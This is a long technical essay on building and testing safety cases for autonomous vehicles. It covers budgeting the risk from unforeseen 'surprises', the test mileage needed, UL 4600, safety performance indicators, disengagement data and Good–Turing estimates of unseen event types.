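Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a simple product for test cars with a safety driver. The rate of failures on the road includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the driver does not rescue it. The same reasoning extends to a car with nobody at the wheel, though the three-factor version here is again a reconstruction. Counting only fatal events, the risk per mile from unhandled surprises is

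U = a × q × d

Here a is the surprise arrival rate (surprises per mile), q is the probability that a surprise gets no safe response, and d is the probability that someone dies when there is no safe response.

Suppose a company sets a limit of four deaths per billion miles for the whole vehicle, which is a little over a third of the American rate in 2013. If it divides the limit equally, the surprise branch gets one death per billion miles. (Equal shares are only a convenience. The company could allow more for surprises, but it would have to tighten the limits on malfunctions, known shortcomings or attacks.) Suppose also that the car meets one surprise per 10,000 miles and that one unhandled surprise in 1,000 kills someone. All these numbers are invented for illustration. The largest acceptable q is then

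q = 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) = 0.01

so the car and its support staff must handle 99% of surprises safely.

This requirement can be tested in the same way as failure-free mileage, by counting surprises instead of miles. A car that handles exactly 99% of surprises has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of handling n in a row, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A run of 299 successes therefore shows with 95% confidence that the car handles at least 99% of surprises. At one surprise per 10,000 miles, that run would take about 3 million miles. Showing the death rate directly would take 3 billion miles without a death.

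To have a good chance of passing, the car must handle more than 99% of surprises. At exactly 99%, it has only a 5% chance of completing the run, and even at 99.9% it has a 74% chance. The test can continue after one failure if the company planned for that in advance, but the requirement then rises to 473 surprises with no more than one failure, or 4.7 million miles. If engineers change the software after the failure, they also have to justify counting the surprises that the old version handled.

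### Where the thousandfold saving comes from

Nearly all of the reduction from an unrealistic three billion test miles to a realistic three million comes from the assumed value of d, so breaking the problem into parts has not solved it by itself.

The required test distance does not depend on how often surprises occur. If surprises were ten times as common, the car would have to handle 99.9% of them to stay within the same limit, and the test would need 2,995 successes instead of 299. But the car would also meet surprises ten times as often, so the test would still take about 3 million miles. That distance is approximately 3d divided by the limit, where d is the average number of deaths per unhandled surprise. A direct test requires 3 divided by the limit, so testing how the car handles surprises shortens the distance by a factor of 1/d. The factor is 1,000 here because the example assumes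 one death per 1,000 unhandled surprises.

| Deaths per unhandled surprise | Share the car must handle safely | Successes needed in a row | Test distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 299 | 3 million miles |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 2,995 | 30 million miles |
| 1 in 10 | 99.99% | about 30,000 | 300 million miles |
| 1 in 1 | 99.999% | about 300,000 | 3 billion miles |

Measuring d on the road would take as much driving as the method was supposed to avoid. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one unhandled surprise in 1,000 is fatal, the company would have to observe 2,995 unhandled surprises without a death. A car that handles 99% of surprises encounters one unhandled surprise per million miles, so observing 2,995 of them would take about 3 billion miles.

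The company would have to get the figure from somewhere else. It might estimate how often an unhandled surprise leads to a collision and how often a collision of that type and speed is fatal. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, point out that research and national accident databases hold plenty of information on how collisions injure people, which helps with the second estimate. The first is harder because the engineers, by definition, did not have these surprises in mind, and no database records how they end.

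An average value of d can also be badly wrong for a particular car. Suppose that 99% of surprises happen on slow streets, where an unhandled one kills someone in one case out of 10,000. The other 1% happen on freeways, where the figure is one in ten. The average across all surprises is about one in 900, close to the company's assumption. If the car handles every surprise on the streets and none on the freeways, it meets the 99% requirement but causes 100 deaths per billion miles, a hundred times the limit. The formula is still correct, but its d must be averaged over the surprises that this car fails to handle, rather than over all surprises.

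Strigini (2021) makes a similar point about safety monitors, which are separate systems that step in when the main one does something dangerous. How much a monitor helps depends on which dangerous states the main system gets into. Koopman and Osyk found that a human supervisor can have more difficulty keeping a test car safe as its automation improves. Remote staff who rarely see a surprise might have the same trouble, in which case reducing a would increase q.

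### Which surprises count

The 299 successes are useful evidence only if those surprises resemble the ones the car will meet in service. Test tracks and simulators alone cannot supply such surprises, because they present only what someone has thought of. The surprises have to come from real roads, though Koopman, Kane and Black note that ordinary human-driven cars could do much of the recording that a simulator needs.

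Recordings from human drivers also have a gap. People avoid some situations so routinely that the data never show the problems those situations would cause. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an automatic braking system that works badly when there is an obstacle on a tight curve. If drivers habitually slow down for such curves, the recordings may contain no sign of the problem. It would then first appear when an automated car took the curve faster and crashed.

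The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 299 surprises came from 30 occasions, such as power cuts in which about ten cars each met dark traffic lights. If all the cars on one occasion succeed or fail together, the company has only 30 independent trials. Thirty successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Under the example's other assumptions, that allows up to 9.5 deaths per billion miles, not far below the human rate.

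Perhaps the worst problem is that the car may not notice a surprise at all. If it flags and handles 98 of every 100 surprises and drives through the other two without noticing them, its log will contain only successes. The true failure rate is 2%, twice the budgeted rate, but most of the missed surprises will leave no trace because only one in 1,000 of them kills anyone. A count of the car's own alerts therefore leaves out the cases most likely to go wrong. Someone has to look for missed surprises in other ways, such as reviewing recordings or asking safety drivers what they saw.

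The company also has to define a safe response before the test. Stopping in the middle of a lane might be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a freeway, or it might block a fire engine. If staff decide whether a response was safe only after seeing that nobody was hurt, they will tend to record lucky escapes as successes.

### How much near misses help

The formula describes the risk at one moment and does not include later repairs. The last sub-claim covers these, stating that engineers fix each kind of surprise before it recurs and causes harm. The numbers in the example seem at first to support this claim. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would meet 100 surprises a day and fail to handle one of them, but it would cause a death only once in 1,000 days, so the company would get about 1,000 warnings for each death. Koopman and Wagner rely on this kind of ratio when they argue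 that, if near misses are much more common than loss events, correcting the causes of near misses can build confidence faster than losses occur.

How useful the warnings are depends on whether they repeat, as with Koopman's two fleets. If the surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, the death will probably come from a kind of surprise that has given no warning.

A cautious safety case would therefore meet the limit without taking credit for future repairs. It would rely mainly on a general ability to respond, such as slowing down early when the scene makes no sense, because one such response can work for thousands of different surprises. This is the proposal's best answer to the heavy tail, since the team no longer has to encounter each kind of surprise in testing. The arithmetic cannot show whether cars can do this reliably, which has to be determined empirically.

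### UL 4600 and the total risk

An argument of this kind needs a standard for assessing the vehicle's risk as a whole. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced such a standard, UL 4600, on 1 April 2020. It covers autonomous vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires a safety argument and evidence on matters such as risk analysis, testing and data integrity.

UL 4600's 281 pages concentrate on the quality of the safety argument, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard does not prescribe a design or a driving test. Koopman told the magazine, "We're not standardizing the product." Much of the text consists of prompts, which Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, compare to asking an engineer, "Have you considered this?"

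Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable for the whole "item". Koopman and Widen take the item to include the infrastructure that supports the vehicle while it runs, so a failure in remote assistance would count toward the total risk. The standard highly recommends adding up the risks, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require, and the sum can include an entry for all unlisted risks.

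The standard lets the people who write the safety case define "safe", but they must show that their argument supports that definition. They could therefore choose a generous limit for surprises, and a reviewer would have to challenge their reasons for it. The figure of four deaths per billion miles in the worked example comes from neither UL 4600 nor the 2019 proposal.

UL 4600 also accepts that a company may be quite uncertain at launch. Koopman and Widen contrast this with ISO 21448, which allows for later improvement but presumes that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk when first released. Under UL 4600, the company must keep checking the claims in its safety case against measurements from the field, known as safety performance indicators. In slides, Koopman (2021) lists this feedback as the way "to handle surprises", alongside engineering rigour, practicable validation and a strong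 safety culture.

The committee expected to revise UL 4600 every year or two as the industry matured, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. By March 2023 the standard was in its third edition, which added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

### The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework

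Wagner and Carlan's framework is a template for a safety case that conforms to UL 4600. They wrote it at Edge Case Research, a safety company where Koopman had been chief technology officer. The 2019 proposal, the 2020 paper on launching and this framework come from overlapping groups of people, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent teams would be.

The framework's top claim is that the "autonomous driver", meaning the system that drives the car, is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain. Three further claims support it:

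```
CLAIM: The autonomous driver is safe enough to operate
       in its operational design domain
 |
 |-- Live It Right: the organisations that build and run it
 |   have sound safety management and culture
 |
 |-- Engineer It Right: the technology is safe by design
 |
 |-- Operate It Right: its operation is safe, and the company
     deals with hazards that come to light in service
```

Wagner and Carlan's tree divides the argument by what the company does, whereas the reconstructed tree divides it by what causes the harm. In their tree, a surprise moves from one branch to another. It first appears under "Operate It Right", when the fleet encounters something the engineers had not foreseen, and becomes an ordinary hazard under "Engineer It Right" once they have analysed it.

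The framework contains a risk budget. For each hazard, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of how causes combine to produce it, and give each cause an expected rate. Data from testing and service then show whether those rates were right. If a measurement contradicts the safety case, the company has to respond, and it may have to ground the fleet while it finds out why. A near miss that fits nowhere in the fault trees would be direct evidence of a surprise. The surprise branch would in effect add an entry to the budget for causes outside the trees.

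Companies' own safety cases also divide the subject differently. Wagner and Carlan credit Uber's self-driving unit as the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars. Aurora, which took over the unit, kept the framework and has five main claims, including one that the vehicle is resilient to "reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events". An unavoidable event may be familiar, such as another driver running a red light, so this claim differs from one about surprises. Waymo classes hazards as architectural, behavioural or operational. A surprise could fall under any of these, but as Wagner and Carlan describe the two companies' top-level claims, neither company sets a separate limit for surprises.

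### How far the parallel with other safety goals goes

Parts of the usual method apply easily to surprises. A company can set a limit on the harm they cause, collect evidence that the limit holds and keep checking after launch. It can also reduce the risk by choosing where the car drives. Wagner and Carlan mention keeping cars away from school zones, bike lanes and dense urban areas. Such restrictions would presumably reduce the number of surprises, or at least the harm they do. The rate of surprises would then depend partly on the company's own decisions, and a rate measured on one set of routes may not hold on another.

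Safety cases for automated cars cannot rely on a complete list of hazards, as traditional ones do. ISO 26262 requires engineers to argue that their safety goals are complete, and it subjects the argument to the most independent kind of review in the standard, because, as Warg and colleagues explain, the later work depends on having a full set of goals. They also argue that an automated car faces a virtually infinite number of situations unless its operating domain is very limited. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dependence in aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where traditional safety cases assume that engineers have analysed all the hazards.

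Warg and colleagues found a way to keep completeness by listing outcomes instead of causes. Their categories cover every possible incident, with no overlaps. One might be a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, and another a collision at between 10 and 70 km/h. Each category gets a maximum frequency. The frequencies must also add up properly for each level of injury:

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ < F

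Here F is the acceptable frequency of, for example, fatal injuries, and each f is the contribution from one category of incident. In a made-up example in the paper, 70% of slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones, so that category counts against two limits. A faulty brake, a blinded camera and an event that nobody foresaw all count against the same limits if they lead to the same kind of collision.

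Setting limits by outcome, with a single budget for all causes, is a serious rival to a separate surprise branch. It is easier to list all the ways a car can hit something than all the reasons why it might, and a single budget avoids arguments about which cause was to blame. But a limit on fatal collisions does not give engineers a way to show, before launch, that unforeseen events will not exceed it. They still need evidence about causes, and evidence about surprises is very different from evidence about brakes. It is probably sensible to set the limits by outcome and use the surprise branch to organise part of the evidence.

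Integrity ratings apply only partly to surprises. Engineers cannot rate an event they have not listed, but they can rate the equipment that responds to surprises. If a car depends on a safe-stop system whenever it meets a situation it cannot handle, a fault in that system is an ordinary hazard, and engineers can develop the system to level D. The rating is evidence that the car will stop when commanded, but not that it will detect when it needs to stop.

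Warg and colleagues doubt that the ratings work well in something as complex as an automated car, even for known hazards. In theory, a goal at level A could depend on thousands of software elements, each with its own level A requirement and each able to violate the goal. The rating would stay at A however many elements there were. A numerical budget would expose the problem, because the engineers would have to add up the elements' failure rates.

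### Events that fit two branches

Some events belong in more than one branch of the safety case. Suppose a sensor fails just as a car meets a kind of roadworks that its designers never considered, and the car crashes because of both. Staff could record the crash as a malfunction or as an unhandled surprise. Recording it under both headings overstates the total risk, which is wasteful but does not make an unsafe car look safe. Leaving it out of both is dangerous, and could easily happen if the hardware team blames the roadworks and the software team blames the sensor.

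The overlap with ISO 21448 is harder to avoid. That standard is meant to reduce unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones, so the surprise branch covers some of the same events. The reconstructed tree separates them by what the engineers know, but the engineers learn more after every incident, so an event can change branches. A crash in an unfamiliar kind of flood is a surprise when it happens. A week later the engineers have identified the triggering condition, and they may be tempted to record the crash as a known shortcoming that they have since repaired. If they do this every time, the surprise branch will show no failures however many people are hurt. This would repeat the fly-fix-fly mistake of no longer counting a failure once it has been explained.

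Staff could prevent this by classifying each event according to what the requirements, training data and test plan contained when it happened, and never reclassifying it. The crash in the flood would stay in the count of unhandled surprises, while the risk of future crashes in similar floods would go under known shortcomings.

Attacks need separate treatment even when the method of attack is new. The calculation with 299 successes assumes that future surprises will come at random from the same mixture as past ones. But an attacker who discovers the one surprise in a hundred that the car cannot handle can repeat it as often as they like, against every car in the fleet.

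## Counting surprises and monitoring vehicles after deployment, 2020–2022

The worked budget assumed that a car meets one surprise per 10,000 miles, but a real company would have to measure that figure. Koopman described a way to do so in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* in December 2020. The company collects everything odd that happens in testing, works out which events came from gaps in its requirements, and tracks how often those occur. If a surprise still occurs every hour at launch, he reasons, surprises will probably continue at about that rate in service.

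### From incident reports to a surprise rate

The events to review include disengagements, when a test car leaves automated mode because the safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. Koopman would add near misses and behaviour that was unexpected but seemed harmless. Engineers look for the cause of each event. They fix ordinary bugs but leave them out of the count.

In the series of posts that includes *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), Koopman describes a test car that was taken to Australia and encountered kangaroos. Its distance estimates assumed that animals keep their feet on the ground. The encounter counts as a surprise because the software did what its designers intended.

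Suppose a team logs 60 incidents in 1,000 hours. It traces 45 to bugs and finds that in another 10, a cautious driver took over when nothing was wrong. The remaining five are surprises, so the surprise arrival rate is one per 200 hours.

The rate of surprises should fall as the car matures. If it rises, either the software has become worse at handling the unknown or the world has changed. For example, if the cars start to log pedestrians crossing the road at 20 miles per hour, rental scooters have probably arrived in the area, and the team needs to add them to the operational design domain.

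### Reliability growth models

Koopman took the idea from software reliability growth models, which engineers have used for more than 40 years to judge when a program is ready to ship. They run the program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. As failures become rarer, they fit a curve to the time between failures to predict how long the program will run before the next one.

The prediction depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a team tests for 1,000 hours a month and finds 40 surprises in the first month and 20 in the second. At least two simple curves fit those counts exactly.

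| Month | Expected surprises if the count halves every month | Expected surprises if the count is 40 divided by the month number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 3.3 |

The count would keep halving if there were a limited number of kinds of surprise, all about equally common, as in Koopman's fleet with 100 kinds. By month 12 the team would wait about 51,000 hours for the next surprise. The decline would be slower if the common kinds disappeared first and left increasingly rare ones, and a surprise would still arrive every 300 hours in month 12. The Goel–Okumoto model roughly matches the halving, and the Musa–Okumoto model, which *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) lists among those in common use, roughly matches the slower decline.

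Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied eight growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. The models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, the better ones predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

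They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for showing that serious failures are very rare. The forecast must hold for the newest version of the software, but if the latest update made the car much worse, the model would keep predicting improvement until the next failure.

Eventually a team may find no surprises at all. The failure-free mileage formula also works for hours, so after t hours without a surprise, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/t per hour. After 100,000 such hours, the limit is one surprise per 33,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day could still meet one every three or four days.

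In the worked budget, a company that took no credit for the car's response would need fewer than one surprise per million miles. Showing this would take 3 million miles without a surprise, or 120,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. The bound uses only the total count, whereas the Good–Turing estimate also uses the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once.

### Why a disengagement count is weaker

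For years California required companies to report every disengagement during testing, and commentators used the totals to rank the companies. But the totals include disengagements caused by bugs, broken parts and caution as well as by surprises. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023, sometimes purely as a precaution. Only 4% of the reports had distinct descriptions of what happened, so nobody outside the companies could have calculated a surprise rate from them.

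A company can also lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues warn against creating incentives to do this. Like Koopman and Osyk, they also expect drivers to become less able to step in as the software improves, so a falling count might partly reflect worse supervision.

Even the trend in disengagements is hard to determine. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. Per mile driven, Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Zoox's stayed flat. Waymo's appeared to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent random events would. After allowing for this extra variation, they could not distinguish Waymo's trend from zero. They also note that disengagement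 counts exclude hazardous behaviour that did not lead to a takeover.

California stopped requiring disengagement reports in 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. Read strictly, this rule could omit many surprises, since a car can work exactly as built and still meet something its designers overlooked. The new rules also require data on hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some surprises would presumably appear in these data.

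A different weakness of a company's own surprise count is that it can be low because nobody looked for surprises. Koopman warns teams not to dismiss an odd event just because it did no immediate harm. If reviewers recognise only one surprise in ten, 100,000 hours with no recognised surprises supports an upper limit of one surprise per 3,300 hours instead of one per 33,000. The company could estimate how many surprises its reviewers miss by giving the same recordings to a second team that has not seen the first team's findings.

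### Safety performance indicators

A surprise rate covers only one branch of the safety case. UL 4600 requires companies to monitor the rest with safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case has a flaw. A measure of ride smoothness, for example, is an SPI only if some claim in the safety case depends on it.

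Koopman suggests counting how often a vehicle's software switches an object between classifications, as Uber's software did with Elaine Herzberg before the Tempe crash. This version uses invented numbers for a fleet that drives 1,000 hours a day.

| Part of the indicator | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The software classifies nearby objects steadily enough to predict their paths |
| Measurement | The number of nearby objects per day that change class three or more times within two seconds |
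| Expected value | 10 a day, from a rate of one per 100 hours in testing |
| Threshold | 20 in one day |
| Response | Engineers look for the cause, and the company restricts the cars if the added risk warrants it |

If nothing has changed and the events are independent, the count will reach 20 by chance about once a year. If the true rate has doubled, the count will reach 20 on about half of all days, so the company should learn of the problem within a few days. The cause might be a bad software update or a new kind of object on the streets.

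Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe possible responses when an indicator crosses its threshold. The company can slow its cars, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. Engineers may also have to change the software, the training data or the safety case itself. An individual car often has no action to take, because some problems show up only in data from the whole fleet.

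The claim can be false even if the indicator stays within its limit. For example, the software might keep giving a strange object the same wrong label, and the flicker count would stay low.

Other indicators can reveal failures that backup systems hide. Koopman imagines a car with two computers, each able to take over from the other. Its engineers assumed in the safety case that a computer would fail once a year, but one fails every ten minutes. Passengers might ride all day without noticing, although both computers will fail together much sooner than the engineers calculated. Indicators can also show that an emergency response fails more often than assumed. If a safe stop works 90% of the time instead of the 99% assumed in the safety case, the risk from failed stops is ten times what the company calculated.

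Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Volkswagen companies, also asked how to tell whether a set of indicators was good enough. They proposed a second layer of monitoring to check this. If a crash occurs and no lower-level indicator gave a warning, the set is incomplete, though this check finds the gap only after somebody may have been hurt. If a threshold is crossed again before engineers have finished analysing the last violation, the safety team is overloaded. If it is crossed again after a repair, the repair did not work, as later happened with some of Waymo's fixes.

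### Leading indicators, lagging indicators and near misses

Crashes, injuries and deaths are lagging indicators, because they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as the flicker count, are supposed to predict harm. According to Ratiu and colleagues, a safety case under UL 4600 cannot rely on lagging indicators alone.

The arithmetic supports this rule. In Koopman and Kane's example, the budget allows one incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres. One incident does not show that the claim is false, since the budget allows for it. If the company sets its alarm at four incidents in that distance, the chance of a false alarm is only 2%, but the chance of detecting a true rate of double the budget is just 14%. The fleet in the flicker example would also take almost seven years to drive 100 million kilometres at 40 kilometres per hour.

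Leading indicators respond faster, but someone has to show that they predict harm. Koopman notes that for human drivers the ratio of minor to serious crashes is known, so counting minor crashes helps predict serious ones. Self-driving cars may not have the same ratio. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing the harm predicted by leading indicators with the harm that followed, and adjusting the indicators to match.

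Near misses have the same problem. A distracted human driver may look up and brake just in time on many occasions before crashing. A car that fails to detect a certain kind of pedestrian won't brake for one at the last second. It will avoid hitting that pedestrian only if their paths happen not to cross, and its log may then contain nothing unusual. The failures that matter most here could therefore produce far fewer near misses per crash than human distraction does.

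The company also has to decide what counts as a near miss. In one of Koopman's examples, a car must never pass a cyclist at less than one metre, and its designers meant it to leave two. A pass at 0.99 metres breaks the limit and requires a response. If the car consistently leaves 1.5 metres, it stays within the limit but isn't doing what its designers intended, and the cause might be dangerous in another situation. The company can find such problems without waiting for a car to hit or frighten a cyclist.

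### Positive Trust Balance

Much of this evidence arrives only after launch. Koopman and Wagner describe the resulting problem as circular, because only large-scale service can show how safe the car is, but the company cannot justify large-scale service without knowing that. Under their 2020 proposal, Positive Trust Balance, the company accepts less confidence at launch and monitors the cars more strictly afterwards. The proposal's four parts are validation, engineering rigour, feedback from the field and safety culture. Engineering rigour includes avoiding known bad practices in machine learning, such as training a system on the data reserved for checking it. Feedback involves monitoring the fleet with safety performance indicators and responding to near misses as well as crashes. A company with a good safety culture would not use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse for neglecting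 ordinary software safety.

Their illustrative test campaign had 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million recorded miles and 10 million miles driven on the road. Even if nobody died in the road miles, the failure-free formula would show only that the death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate in 2013. Simulation could narrow the range of possible death rates, but only if the recordings it used contained the right events.

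This uncertainty puts other road users at risk, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it. Suppose a company is 95% sure that its car causes 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, but sees a 5% chance that the true figure is 10.9, ten times the human rate of 1.09. The weighted average is 0.93, slightly better than the human rate, so the company could honestly expect a positive risk balance. If it then ran 5,000 cars day and night at 25 miles per hour and the higher figure was correct, the cars would kill about 119 people in a year, compared with about 12 for human drivers over the same distance.

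Koopman and Wagner's approach includes small pilots, which greatly reduce this danger. In the bad case, a pilot of 100 cars would kill two or three people in a year, and the company would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one death. It should see injuries and near misses much sooner. A pilot is less likely to detect that a car is twice as dangerous as a human driver, because there would be a 62% chance of no deaths in the year. The pilot would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would also miss many of the rarer surprises.

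The promises to respond to near misses and maintain a strong safety culture are harder for outsiders to check. Koopman and Wagner ask for transparency, but they set no limit on how uncertain a company may be when it launches. The approach seems defensible for a small pilot with published indicators and a fleet that grows only while those indicators remain acceptable. It is much weaker if the company alone decides when to expand. California's 2026 rules give the DMV some control over expansion by letting it restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it.

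### Indicators computed while driving

Fleet indicators help engineers improve the next version of the software, but they may not help a car that is facing a surprise now. In *DRSPI*, Diaz and Woon (2022), both of Retrospect Technology, proposed calculating some of the indicators on board while the car drives. They accepted the heavy-tail argument against relying on a cycle of driving, failing and fixing, and concluded that a safe car must "know when it doesn't know".

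In their framework, engineers attach indicators to claims low in the safety case, where a violation may appear before anything dangerous happens. They give each indicator at least one action the car can take to improve it. For example, a low-level claim might be that the camera and the laser scanner agree on the positions of nearby objects to within half a metre. If they start to disagree by more, the car infers that it may have met something unknown. It doesn't need to identify the cause. It slows down to give its sensors more time, and returns to normal speed once they agree again.

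This would put a number on the sub-claim that the vehicle recognises surprises, and one indicator could cover many kinds of surprise. It works only for surprises that disturb something the car measures. If both sensors agree on the position of a patrol car but the software has no representation of a traffic break, the half-metre claim holds and the car drives on. More sensitive thresholds would catch more surprises but also make the car slow down unnecessarily, which can be dangerous on a fast road.

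Diaz and Woon included an example application, but nobody seems to have published a later test of DRSPI. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Selva Kumar (2024) developed a related framework that uses safety performance indicators to monitor a driving system with several channels and identify hazardous scenarios.

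## Statistical bounds on events not yet seen, since 2019

Koopman's two hypothetical fleets initially encounter surprises at the same rate, but testing and repair help only the fleet with few kinds of surprise. An old statistical method can distinguish such fleets using their logs. Since 2019, researchers have also worked on combining a clean driving record with other evidence, which might let a company drive fewer miles than the failure-free formula requires.

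### The Good–Turing estimate

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Suppose someone draws n items at random and sorts them into kinds. The obvious estimate of each kind's probability is its share of the sample. But these shares add up to one, and so, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, they leave no probability for kinds that have not appeared. Good and Turing estimated the total probability of the unseen kinds as

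(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give an example in which the possible letters are a, b, c and d and the sample is b, c, b. Only c appears exactly once among the three draws, so the estimated probability that the next letter will be new is one third.

It is easiest to see why this works by using miles. A kind of surprise with a rate of λ per mile has a probability of λTe^(−λT) of turning up exactly once in T miles. Adding this up over all the kinds and dividing by T gives

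λ₁e^(−λ₁T) + λ₂e^(−λ₂T) + … + λₙe^(−λₙT)

The same sum gave the rate of surprises remaining after testing in the two fleets. A team can therefore estimate that rate by dividing the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once by the miles driven, without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

One of Koopman's fleets faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000, and both meet about one surprise per million miles.

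| Miles driven | Surprises logged | Expected single sightings with 100 kinds | Expected single sightings with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 million | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.05 | 990 |

After a billion miles, the fleet with 100 kinds will almost certainly have no single sightings. The fleet with 100,000 kinds will have about 990, so its estimated rate of unseen kinds is 990 per billion miles, or about one per million, which matches the rate calculated earlier from the fleet's construction. The two fleets' logs already differ clearly after 100 million miles.

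Unseen kinds of event may remain even if no kind in the log was seen exactly once. By the same reasoning as in the failure-free formula, a billion-mile log with no such kind shows with 95% confidence only that the expected rate of unseen kinds is below three per billion miles.

A better statistical method would not improve the estimate much. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, for a large number n of surprises, the estimate's typical error is at most about 0.79/√n, whatever the mixture of kinds. With 1,000 surprises, that is 2.5 percentage points. They also prove that no method can guarantee a typical error below about 0.5/√n.

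The team has to keep logging a kind of surprise after fixing it. If the repaired software handles the event and nobody records it, every kind will appear in the log only once. The fleet with 100 kinds would then show about 100 single sightings after a billion miles, and its estimated rate of unseen kinds would be more than 2,000 times too high. Clustered events make the estimate too low. If a freak storm causes the same surprise in seven cars in one night, the log contains seven sightings of something that has happened once, and the storm adds nothing to the estimate. The team should count the storm as one sighting.

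### Severity and the definition of a kind

The estimate treats harmless and deadly surprises alike. The worked budget for the surprise branch assumed that one unhandled surprise in 1,000 kills someone. At that rate, the unseen kinds of surprise in the fleet with 100,000 kinds would cause about one death per billion miles if the car handled none of them, which is just within the budget. If one in ten were fatal, they would cause 99 deaths per billion miles, about nine times the human rate in 2013. The log would contain the same 990 single sightings in both cases.

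The estimate also gives only the total probability of all unseen outcomes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* treats estimating the probability of each unseen outcome as a different statistical problem. A team worried about one particular event it has never seen, such as a traffic break, would have to return to the failure-free formula.

The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind can range from 0% to 100%, depending on how a team defines a "kind". In his essay on edge cases, Koopman compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the fixed sign and then go, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round. An engineer could count these as two sightings of one kind, "person beside a stop sign", or as two kinds seen once each. If a team sorted 1,000 surprises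 under five broad headings, it would probably find no kind seen only once, and the estimate would be 0%. If it treated every difference of detail as important, it would find 1,000 such kinds, and the estimate would be 100%.

The most useful rule is probably to count two surprises as the same kind if one repair handles both, because the estimate then measures how much repair work remains. Engineers could check whether a repair handles both by running the repaired software on recordings of similar surprises. They should also set the sorting rules before they look at the log, since a company that wants a low estimate could otherwise get one by counting more events as the same kind.

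Even with good rules, the method assumes that future surprises will come from the same mixture as past ones. Koopman points out that the world keeps changing, so some future kinds of surprise do not exist yet and could not have appeared in the sample.

### Blind-spot mass

A situation can also cause trouble if the training data contain only a few examples of it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, proposed measuring the total probability of all situations, or "states", that appear fewer than τ times in a dataset:

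B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over every state x with fewer than τ examples

With τ = 1, this is the total probability of the unseen states, which the Good–Turing estimate is meant to measure.

Pal and colleagues tested the idea on motion sensors and hospital records, not on vehicles. One dataset had 1,674 short wrist-sensor recordings of 12 activities, such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. Another had 275 hospital admissions, sorted by main diagnosis code. In both, states with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the probability. They conclude that such blind spots are a general property of machine learning in use.

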